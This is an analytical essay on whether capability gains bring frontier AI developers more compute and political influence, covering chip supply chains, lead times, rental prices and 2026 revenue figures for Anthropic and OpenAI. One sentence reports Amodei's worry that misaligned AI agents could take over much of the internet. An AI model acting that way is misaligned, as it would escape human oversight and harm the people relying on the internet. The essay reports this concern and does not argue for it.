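# Whether AI Capability Gains Bring a Developer More Compute and Political Influence

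## The claim and what would make it true

A few companies train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each depends on compute, the chips and data centers it uses to train and run its models, and each deals with governments that are still deciding how to treat AI. Some also say they want the arrival of very powerful AI to go well for everyone, not only for their shareholders.

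One common view is that a developer with that aim should build the best model it can. The best model brings in money to buy chips, and politicians want to hear from the developer that built it. A developer that falls behind has neither the money nor the political attention, however good its intentions.

Dubach, writing as an outsider on a personal blog, summarizes the argument: a company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, because otherwise companies that care less will set it, and from the frontier it can hire the best researchers and argue about policy with credibility. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a piece of careers advice, applies the same reasoning to lobbying for helpful laws and to buying or merging with rival projects, which either require being at the cutting edge or work better from there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more guarded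 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In his "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He thinks this works better for the company in the lead, though it also works, less powerfully, from further back, and he concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The strategy has long had critics. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, included successful but careful AI projects among four useful kinds of work, but noted that many of his readers thought such projects did net harm.

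The claim is different from the arguments for continuing to build frontier models, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends work on frontier models by arguing that some dangers, and some methods for dealing with them, only appear in large models. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Karnofsky told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that rivals would welcome an Anthropic slowdown, since it would improve their own chances of winning and of recruiting. These are reasons not to drop out, but they don't show that a developer gains chips or political influence by moving from second place to first, or by finishing its next model three months sooner.

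### Five premises

A capability gain is an improvement in what a developer's best model can do, measured against that developer's own earlier model. A capability lead is how far its best model is ahead of the next developer's, stated in months. If all the top developers improve at the same speed, all of them make gains and nobody's lead changes. With these terms in hand, the claim rests on five premises:

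1. **Revenue.** A capability gain raises the developer's revenue, or raises what investors expect its revenue to become.
2. **Purchase.** That money buys compute which the developer would not otherwise have had.
3. **Efficiency.** A better model also gets more out of the compute the developer already has.
4. **Influence.** A better model gives the developer influence over governments and the public.
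5. **Timing.** All this happens before the critical period ends.

Revenue can rise because a better model does work that no model could do before, or because customers switch from a rival. Only the second requires the developer to be ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's growth in 2026 is a convenient example. Most published figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked far less over the past twelve months. Investors matter because they can provide money before customers do.

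The most important words in the purchase premise are "would not otherwise have had." If a developer signed a contract two years ago for chips arriving this month, it will get them however capable its newest model is, so those chips are not evidence that capability brings a developer more compute.

The efficiency premise can hold without new hardware. A model that writes code and helps to design experiments may help its developer find better algorithms, which do more with the same chips. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. It also sets out one of the strongest objections, that finding better algorithms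 requires experiments, which require chips.

Political influence is the ability to make a government act differently than it otherwise would. A developer that lobbies for a law that would have passed anyway has not influenced the outcome. A developer can also influence government through the public, for instance by raising the salience of AI, which is how much attention voters and politicians give it compared with other issues.

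The critical period is the time when decisions about very capable AI have their largest effect. Its length and starting date are in dispute.

The premises describe three separate routes. The first requires both revenue and purchase, since the revenue adds no compute unless it buys extra chips. The other two, efficiency and influence, could work even if no chips were for sale, so showing that chips have run out would rule out only the first. Timing applies to all three, because a benefit that comes too late is worth nothing for this purpose, however large it is.

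### The opposing argument

Opponents can grant that a better model is worth a lot of money, but they doubt that the money or the attention will turn into anything useful soon enough.

Chip supply is nearly fixed over a few months, because new factories and data centers take far longer to build. Economists measure this with the short-run supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises within about a year when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity were 0.1 (an invented figure), buyers who pushed the price up by 30 percent would get only 3 percent more chips. The rest of their money would go into higher prices and into determining who gets the existing chips, though contracts signed long before have already settled much of that allocation. In April 2026 Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* described companies that could not have overspent on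 compute if they had tried, because the supply chain could not supply more.

Institutions are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a day to say hello to another tree. He uses the comparison to urge governments to hurry. An opponent can use it to point out that by the time a legislature acts, the model that impressed it may be two generations old.

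Rivals also catch up. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026), an article about Anthropic's strong start to the year, opens by observing that supremacy in AI can be fleeting. If a lead lasts four months and a data center takes eighteen to build, the developer may no longer be ahead when the first new chips start running. On this view, a lead gained just before the decisive period does the developer little good, and gaining it has sped up the race.

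### How developers get compute, and what they use it for

A developer can rent computing time from a cloud company that owns the chips and the building. It can lease a particular cluster for a term of years while another company keeps the ownership and the debt. Or it can build a data center, alone or with partners, which means finding land and power as well as chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips people mean when they talk about compute, but Google and Amazon also design chips and supply them to developers.

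Lead time is the delay between ordering a chip or a data center and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how this delay has grown. Frontier models once needed only small amounts of rented compute. By the 2020s, companies were buying tens of thousands of chips at a time, with long negotiations and deliveries, and further scaling requires new large data centers and more chip factories.

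Because computing capacity takes a long time to build, developers have to forecast demand when they buy it. *The Compute Crunch* by Ojha quotes Amodei on facing this problem when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. He had to choose how much capacity to buy, and it would take a year or two to build. Ordering too much could leave the company owing money it did not have, while ordering too little would mean turning customers away. According to Ojha, OpenAI later told the market in a memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by securing too little, and blamed the shortage for Anthropic's unreliable service.

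Lenders may doubt that a young developer will still be paying in year five, because the sums are large and the contracts long. A richer company can offer a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if the borrower or tenant stops paying. So a developer's access to chips depends partly on whether a richer company will offer one.

Once the chips are running, the developer divides them between research, which includes experiments and training new models, and inference, which means running finished models for customers or the developer's own staff. ChinaTalk describes a continuing contest for chips inside the leading companies, because a chip used for research is unavailable for deployment. OpenAI made one such choice publicly when it closed its video product Sora, which Semafor reports was a way to free compute for other work.

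### Total compute, a developer's share, and what it does with the share

People often say that capability "brings compute" without saying which quantity they mean. There is the total compute in the world, there is one developer's share of that total, and there is what the developer can do with its share. Multiplied together, with efficiency standing for the quality of the algorithms, they give effective compute:

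effective compute = world total × developer's share × efficiency

AI computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Suppose the world has 20 million of these and one developer has 2 million, a 10 percent share, but wants the equivalent of 3 million. If world supply grows by half and the developer keeps its share, it reaches 3 million without gaining relative to the rest of the world. If supply does not grow, other users have to give up a million. If the developer's researchers make its algorithms 50 percent more efficient, its existing 2 million will do the work of 3 million, and no one loses any hardware.

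Excitement about AI in general can increase the world's total compute, which benefits every developer, while one developer's success is more likely to increase its share of that total. People most often confuse the two when they apply an argument about countries to companies. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, but it is discussing the United States and China, which have unequal access to chips because of export controls. American developers buy from largely the same suppliers, so the argument may not apply to a single company.

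A larger share of compute does not guarantee more research, either. Suppose the same developer splits its 2 million chips evenly between research and inference. It releases a much better model, and the proceeds buy it 400,000 more chips. But demand for the model rises so much that serving customers now takes 1.6 million. That leaves 800,000 for research, a fifth less than before, although the developer's share of world compute has risen from 10 to 12 percent. The developer could ration its customers, but it would lose revenue. The newsletter benn suggests that the AI race may be closer to a bike race, where whoever is in front takes the headwind, than to the science-fiction version, where the best model helps to build the next one and a small gap grows into an insurmountable one.

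### Being big, being best and being trusted

Influence is similarly ambiguous, because it can come from size, capability or trust. A big company employs people, builds data centers in many districts and can afford lobbyists, so officials have to take it into account even if its model is second-rate. Governments also have reason to talk to the company with the best model. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The developer of such a model will also probably see the next danger before outsiders do. Finally, officials may listen to a company because they trust what it says. Leicht points out in *Anthropic Against Itself* that a frontier developer's warning about its own technology carries weight because the developer has some incentive not to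 raise false alarms. He thinks whistleblowing fits poorly with Anthropic's other roles as a competitor and policy campaigner.

A developer can be smaller than its rivals and still have better models. In 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, Fortune reported that it had by some measures overtaken its larger rivals OpenAI and Google in business use, though its brand was less familiar to the public than ChatGPT. A developer can also earn trust for reasons other than its size or the quality of its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the company's original safety policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. If that is right, Anthropic gained this influence by publishing rules, not by scoring well on a benchmark, though the same rules might have drawn less notice if an unknown company had published them. In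 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes Amodei's admission that a company can lead by example from second place, and objects that a company that races to set an example induces others to race.

A capability gain directly affects only one of these, quality. It makes a company bigger if it brings in more revenue. It could raise or lower trust, since officials alarmed by a model may start listening to its developer or may want to restrain it.

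### Why the answer depends on time

Suppose a developer finishes a much better model today, and the extra chips it can now afford start running nine months later. If the critical period starts today and lasts six months, those chips contribute nothing to it. If it lasts three years, the developer has them for 27 of the 36 months.

The length of the period is only half of the matter, because the gain may come well before the period begins. With the same nine-month delay, the developer gets the following use out of its new chips:

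| Length of critical period | Gain arrives as it starts | Gain arrives 6 months before | Gain arrives 12 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 of 6 months | 3 of 6 months | 6 of 6 months |
| 3 years | 27 of 36 months | 33 of 36 months | 36 of 36 months |

A short critical period is therefore a strong objection to a last-minute sprint, but not to a gain made a year ahead of the period. Nobody can be sure which column applies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. He also hopes that slowing down might add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) works with a lead of two to nine months for a company acting on its own and one to three years with help from the American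 government.

The nine-month delay also applies only to purchased chips. A developer's own engineers can start using a better model as soon as it works, so any efficiency gain might come within a six-month period, while new hardware would arrive too late. A statute might take longer than either, though a worried minister could call the same week. How long the advantage lasts matters too. If a rival matches the model after four months, the developer keeps the chips it has already contracted for but can no longer tell customers, investors or officials that it has the best model.

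## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Many companies help make an AI chip and put it into use, and extra spending on chips increases the supply only as fast as the slowest of those companies can expand. The number of suppliers ranges from dozens for some steps to only one in the world for another.

### From the lithography machine to the grid

Factories make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on wafers, thin discs of silicon, with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this. It shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Increases of 30 percent in each of the following two years would bring shipments to roughly 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years.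 Some customers are already asking about machines for 2030. Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months, and that installing a machine and reaching good yields brings the total to about two years. Upgrading machines already in factories adds capacity sooner.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC in Taiwan has the vast majority of the world's manufacturing capacity at 3 nanometers, the generation many new AI chips use. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build from scratch and that a major upgrade to an existing one takes about two. TSMC seems able to build a new factory in less than four years where it already has a site. On its October 2026 earnings call, transcribed by 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, it announced another 3-nanometer factory in Tainan. Volume production there should start in the first half of 2028, some 15 to 20 months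 after the call, although planning probably began earlier. Other 3-nanometer factories should open in Tainan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028, and TSMC is also converting older 5-nanometer equipment. Even so, it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports from the same call.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Three firms supply essentially all of it (Akimitsu, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). HBM takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the ratio could rise to nearly four (The Decoder, *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, 2026). Making more HBM therefore means giving up a larger amount of memory for phones and computers. Memory makers are buying equipment quickly, and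 ASML expects its memory-related sales to rise by about 75 percent in 2026. But that equipment also needs installing, so Epoch AI's figure of two years for upgrading a factory is probably a fair guide here too.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory on a thin silicon wiring layer. TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Akimitsu finds that a single firm does close to 90 percent of advanced packaging work. Packaging capacity has grown faster than the rest of the chain. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce that TSMC will reach 120,000 to 140,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that its shortfall will shrink from about 20 percent to about 10 percent over the year.

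Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data center to hold them takes one to two years, or two to three for the largest sites. But many firms can build one, and a determined buyer can move faster. xAI, for example, completed its Colossus data center in 122 days.

Supplying a data center with power can take longer than constructing the building. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) gives lead times of three to five years for large power transformers, and the queue to connect to the grid adds to that. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability requirement in its auction to secure generating capacity for 2027/28. Epoch AI estimates that a site with over a million AI chips could need more than 1,000 megawatts, so the shortfall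 is about as much power as six such sites would need.

| Step | Suppliers | Time to add capacity | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One | About 2 years, with installation | Short through 2028 |
| Leading-edge wafers | One dominant | About 2 years for an upgrade, 4–5 for a new factory from scratch | Short, and tighter in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three | Perhaps 2 years | Short |
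| Advanced packaging | One with close to 90% | Shortfall halving within a year | Easing |
| Chips in racks | Four large chip designers | About 6 months to buy | Limited by the steps above |
| Data center | Many | 1–3 years, sometimes far less | Varies by site |
| Grid connection | Usually the local utility | 3–5 years for a large transformer | Short in some regions |

These times overlap because a company can put up a building while TSMC makes the chips for it. The total wait therefore depends on the longest delay rather than on the sum of the delays.

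### Memory, packaging, wafers or power

In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies, the processors themselves. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits that year, because AI companies could outbid other buyers for more wafers but had almost no other buyers left to outbid for HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* dates the worst of the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025.

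TechSoda argues that memory replaced packaging as the limit on AI chip supply in the first half of 2026, because packaging shortages eased but chips didn't arrive any sooner. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. This supports TechSoda's argument but isn't conclusive, since newer chips also carry more memory. Nvidia's pricing is more direct evidence. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia told large customers that servers shipping from early 2027 would cost over 15 percent more, an increase the reports attribute to memory costs.

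But wafers have become scarce as well. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, calculates that AI took just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI's figure is only 12 percent because Epoch AI counts 3- to 5-nanometer production together, in a year when Nvidia's main chips still used the older part of that range. Newer AI chips have moved to 3 nanometers, where fewer wafers are available.

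The case for power as the limit is weaker on present evidence. A teaching calculator from Stanford treats the slowest-growing input as the limit on the whole system. With energy for AI growing by 15 percent a year and chip production by 45 percent, it identifies energy as that limit. Its page describes it as a "pedagogical toy", and the two growth rates aren't directly comparable, because newer chips do more work per watt and compute can therefore grow faster than the power supply. TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power at American data centers and reported good results. The company has an interest in sounding confident, but it also has reason to check carefully, since it would be left with expensive idle factories if its customers couldn't power their chips.

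Memory and 3-nanometer wafers seem to limit how many AI chips the world can make in late 2026, while power limits where and when some of them can run. That could change if chip output grows as planned through 2028, because electrical transformers not yet ordered may well arrive after the chips they are meant to power.

### Why threefold growth may not last

Developers' compute has been growing roughly threefold a year. A rough breakdown from 2026 attributes this to better chips (a factor of 1.4), new chip factories (1.2) and wafers that AI takes from other products such as phones (1.8):

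1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3.0

Chips can go on improving and companies can go on building factories, but AI cannot take more than all of the wafers. When there are none left to take, the growth rate falls:

1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7

At threefold growth a tenfold increase takes about two years. At 1.7-fold growth it takes more than four.

The annual growth factor of 1.4 is the traditional pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years. Some parts of the chip improve more slowly. Memory bandwidth grows 28 percent a year, according to the Stanford calculator, so work that depends on moving data in and out of memory will gain less.

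The 1.2 for new factories is harder to check. TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, well below the 20 percent that 1.2 implies. But most of the new capacity will be in advanced technology, and TSMC expects capacity at 2 nanometers, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027. ASML's rising shipments are also consistent with faster growth, although a 30 percent rise in annual shipments does not raise wafer output by 30 percent, because factories add the new machines to those they already have. For leading-edge wafers, 1.2 seems reasonable and may be low for 2027 and 2028.

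The 1.8 figure looks too high from here on. If AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers rises from 60 to 86 percent, it grows by a factor of 1.4. Going from 86 to 100 percent the following year would multiply it by less than 1.2 and leave no 3-nanometer wafers for anyone else. With these figures, AI chip output, measured in computing power, would grow about 2.4-fold in 2027, just under twofold in 2028 and 1.7-fold after that, so the slowdown would start in 2027. AI companies could soften it by also outbidding phone makers for 2-nanometer wafers.

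Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, compared with threefold growth in the world total of chips. Spending is an imperfect measure of chips, since higher rents inflate it and better chips deliver more for each dollar, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Developers could also outgrow the world total for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips.

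Moving wafers from smartphones to AI chips is probably the fastest way to get more AI chips out of existing factories, and weak demand for phones is already freeing some wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for smartphones would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's newest TPUs. For comparison, Epoch AI puts TSMC's 2024 output of H100s at one to two million, and a Rubin is far more powerful than an H100.

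The breakdown already includes this, as the 1.8, so it can't also count as an extra reserve. Phone makers are also still in the market. Smartphones supplied 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue rose 10 percent from the previous quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Each additional Rubin chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

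### Do bigger projects take longer?

Epoch AI argues that growth will slow because bigger projects have longer lead times. Renting up to about $30 million of compute involves almost no delay, but a $300 billion investment would be delayed four or five years by the need to build new chip factories. Each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year.

Epoch AI's argument that longer lead times slow growth also depends on how investors behave, because companies could otherwise avoid the slowdown by ordering everything early. A thousandfold expansion is too risky to fund all at once, so investors fund a smaller one, wait to see whether it makes money, and then decide about the next. They wait longer when each project takes longer. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, based on figures up to mid-2025. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar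 cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would push this back to about 2035.

So far the delays have lengthened, as Epoch AI expected, but investors have not waited. OpenAI's threefold growth in compute spending is faster than the 2.2-fold growth of a year earlier, though higher prices may explain some of the difference. Buyers have responded to the long waits by ordering earlier. ASML's chief executive says that chipmakers are securing more long-term commitments from their customers and are building faster as a result.

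Epoch AI had allowed for something like this, noting that investors might find other ways to judge returns before a project was finished, and that lead times might grow by as little as four months for each tenfold increase. A little over a year is also a short test of a forecast that runs to 2035. Still, the episode shows that long lead times need not slow growth while buyers are confident enough to order years ahead. If buyers lost that confidence, the delays would start to slow growth in the way Epoch AI described.

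### What rents say about elasticity

Rents for AI chips rose in 2026, but by very different amounts depending on the chip and the type of contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip. Short-term rents for the H100 and the newer B200 fell at one point in the first quarter to about 23 percent below their January level, then recovered in the spring, according to the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). The recovery could be abrupt, with the B200 rising from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks, according to Tunguz's *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (2026).

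Between January and October, rents rose 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Measures of rent differ even for the same chip in the same week. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

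An estimate of the price elasticity of chip supply should include only the chips that exist because the price went up. Most of the chips that arrived in 2026 came from factories and orders that predate the rise in rents, so dividing the growth in compute by the rise in rents overstates the elasticity. If compute tripled while H100 rents rose by 35 percent, for example, that calculation would give almost 6, making supply look very responsive to price.

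The B200's rental price rose 114 percent in six weeks. If owners responded by finding 5 percent more B200s to rent out, which is generous for so short a time, the elasticity of supply would be 0.04. Suppliers have more room to respond over a year. If rents ran 50 percent above expectations and manufacturers made 10 percent more chips than planned by converting lines and upgrading machines, the elasticity would be 0.2. The 5 and 10 percent are guesses, but what manufacturers did in 2026 suggests that the elasticity is low. TSMC raised its forecast for sales growth that year to 44 percent but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), and the extra factory it announced will produce nothing until 2028. The response should be much larger over three years. TSMC plans to invest significantly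 more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 alone is $75 billion.

Supply responds slowly partly because high rents take time to reach the companies that would have to expand. The owner of an H200 could charge more than twice as much to rent it out in October as in January, but Nvidia's servers become about 15 percent more expensive only in 2027. ASML has negotiated higher prices with its main customers, but expects the full effect in 2028 or later. Akimitsu notes that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, raising its price barely changes the product's price. Chip buyers could therefore afford to pay far more for lithography, but ASML would still need time to build the machines.

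TSMC's caution also limits how fast supply can grow. It checks its customers' finances and building sites because a factory takes many years to earn back its cost, and one year of high rents doesn't guarantee that it will. Even if equipment were plentiful, TSMC might not build factories for a surge in demand that it expected to pass.

### Old chips and substitutes

Existing chips are another source of supply. High rents encourage owners to keep old ones running, and Asianet Newsable reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. Across all the chips in the same data, rents were 9 to 143 percent higher than if they had fallen steadily to zero over six years. But Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which covers posted prices over a longer period, shows that the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November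 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The listings in that sample change from month to month, so the comparison is rough.

How long old chips stay in service makes little difference to total supply while the stock of compute is growing fast. If the stock triples every year and nobody scraps anything, chips over three years old provide one twenty-seventh of the total, or less than 4 percent. If it grows 1.7-fold a year, they provide about a fifth, so maintaining old chips becomes much more worthwhile once growth slows.

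Predictions of scarcity can also fail because high prices lead people to find more of a resource or use something else. The economist Julian Simon made this argument and won a 1980 bet against the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. The same could happen with compute, through other designers' chips or better algorithms.

Differences between compute and metals weaken the comparison, at least for the next few years. Mines in many countries can produce copper, but Google's and Nvidia's chips need much the same advanced wafers and memory, so switching between them doesn't relieve the shortage at TSMC. New manufacturers take years to get started. As of October 2026, TSMC was still only discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, an Elon Musk factory project. Simon also had ten years for his mechanism to work, and in some other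 decades Ehrlich would have won. His victory is a good reason to doubt that compute will still be scarce in 2036, but it offers almost no support for expecting the shortage to ease by next summer.

### Three, twelve and thirty-six months

The growth factors above are for the output of new chips. Growth in the total in use slows more gradually. Suppose the world made 100 units of compute last year, after output had tripled every year for many years. Earlier years' output adds another 50, for a stock of 150. If output this year is only about 1.7 times last year's, or 168 units, the stock still slightly more than doubles, to 318.

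The table below applies the same arithmetic over longer periods. The low figures assume that, from now on, AI can take no more wafers from other products. The high figures assume that threefold growth continues. They also assume that memory and power keep up, which may not happen.

| From now | Growth in installed compute | What a surge in demand today could add |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About 25 to 30 percent | Almost nothing beyond higher rents and chips changing hands |
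| 12 months | 2.1-fold to 3-fold | Some chips from phone wafers, converted lines and upgraded machines |
| 36 months | 7-fold to 27-fold | Output from new factories, memory lines and power plants, if companies order them soon |

With SemiAnalysis' forecast of AI's share of wafers, growth over 36 months would be about 11-fold.

The 36-month row is the only one in which a developer's success today could substantially affect the world's supply of chips. Even then, the developer has no special claim on the added chips. If its growth persuades TSMC to build another factory, the chips will go to whichever customers have contracted for them.

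## How a better model becomes revenue

A developer needs money to contract for chips years ahead, or it must borrow from lenders who expect it to have money later. How much revenue a better model brings in depends on what customers can do with it and what else they could buy.

### Reliability and price

Imagine a job with 20 steps, all of which a model has to get right. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the whole job correctly only 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds 82 percent of the time. Suppose a correct job is worth $100 to the customer and a failed one costs $60, because someone has to find the mistake and repair it. The two models are then worth, per job:

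0.36 × $100 − 0.64 × $60 ≈ −$2

0.82 × $100 − 0.18 × $60 ≈ $71

Nobody would use the weaker model for this job even if it were free. A gain of four percentage points per step creates a new market, so a modest improvement can lead to a jump in revenue. On a harder job, the same gain might earn nothing because the model would still fail too often to be worth using.

How much the developer can charge depends on the next best model. With no competitor, it could charge up to $71. If a rival charges $10 for a model that completes the job 75 percent of the time, which makes it worth $60, the customer gains $50 by choosing the rival. The developer can then charge no more than $21 for its better model. If the rival catches up completely, the price falls to $10 and most of the benefit goes to customers.

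### Two revenue histories

The table compares the run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. "Press" marks figures from journalists' reports rather than a company announcement, a filing or a named executive.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main releases since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1B | | |
| End of 2025 | $9B | About $20B (press) | Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| March–April 2026 | Over $30B | Over $25B (press) | Claude Opus 4.6; Mythos Preview, for selected partners |
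| May–June 2026 | Over $47B | About $29B (calculated) | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 |
| End of July to mid-August | $65B (press) | Over $40B (press) | GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work, Claude Opus 5 |
| End of September | $71B | Close to $50B | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| End of October | $81B | | |
| End of November | | About $50B (press) | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 |

Anthropic's run rate grew fivefold in the five months to late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* reports that the figures for September and October come from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic bases its run rate on 28 days of pay-per-use fees and one month of subscriptions.

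Anthropic's booked revenue fits the run rates well. The company took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and $17 billion in the third. Multiplied by four, those figures come to about $19 billion, $46 billion and $68 billion.

OpenAI's figures are less reliable. In late September Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The real figure was about $50 billion, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later confirmed on the record. OpenAI blamed the gap on the inclusion of its partners' gross revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a partisan repost that relays the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that annualized revenue rose 70 percent in the third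 quarter (Exame, *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman*, 2026), which implies about $29 billion at the end of June. A company climbing from $29 billion to $50 billion should bring in about $10 billion over the quarter, which matches the revenue that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes to an unnamed source.

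### What followed each release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Friar told staff that July added more recurring revenue than the whole second quarter, according to 赵's *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话：7月一个月顶过整个二季度*. By mid-August the run rate was above $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Darth Sahara's *OpenAI удвоила темп выручки за 2026 год и превысила $40 млрд* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most famous model of the year, went on sale only in September. So roughly half of the third quarter's increase came before Astra, and some of the rest would probably have come without it.

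Sales stopped growing soon afterwards. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. The Journal's sources blame a cool reception for GPT-6.2. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the model had not been released by late October, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best offering until GPT-6.2 arrived. If growth did stop at the end of September, Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 that month is at least as plausible a cause.

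Anthropic's own figures show the same pattern. Its run rate rose by about $6 billion over August and September, then by $10 billion in October alone. Mowshowitz attributes the slow summer partly to model quality, since users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while Astra impressed them. He predicted a rebound with Opus 5.5. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. The $65 billion figure for July comes from a press report. If the true number was $62 billion, growth in August and September was about 7 percent a month instead of 4.5, still only half of October's 14 percent.

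These episodes suggest that customers respond to a better model within weeks. They don't show how much of the response is due to the model, because developers usually make other changes at the same time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, on the same day as GPT-5.6. It had been cutting prices since June, and in August it appointed a new head of revenue.

### The AI Futures Project's tenfold rule

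The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a rule of thumb that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By this rule, a one-point gain corresponds to about 17 percent more revenue, and a three-point gain to about 58 percent more.

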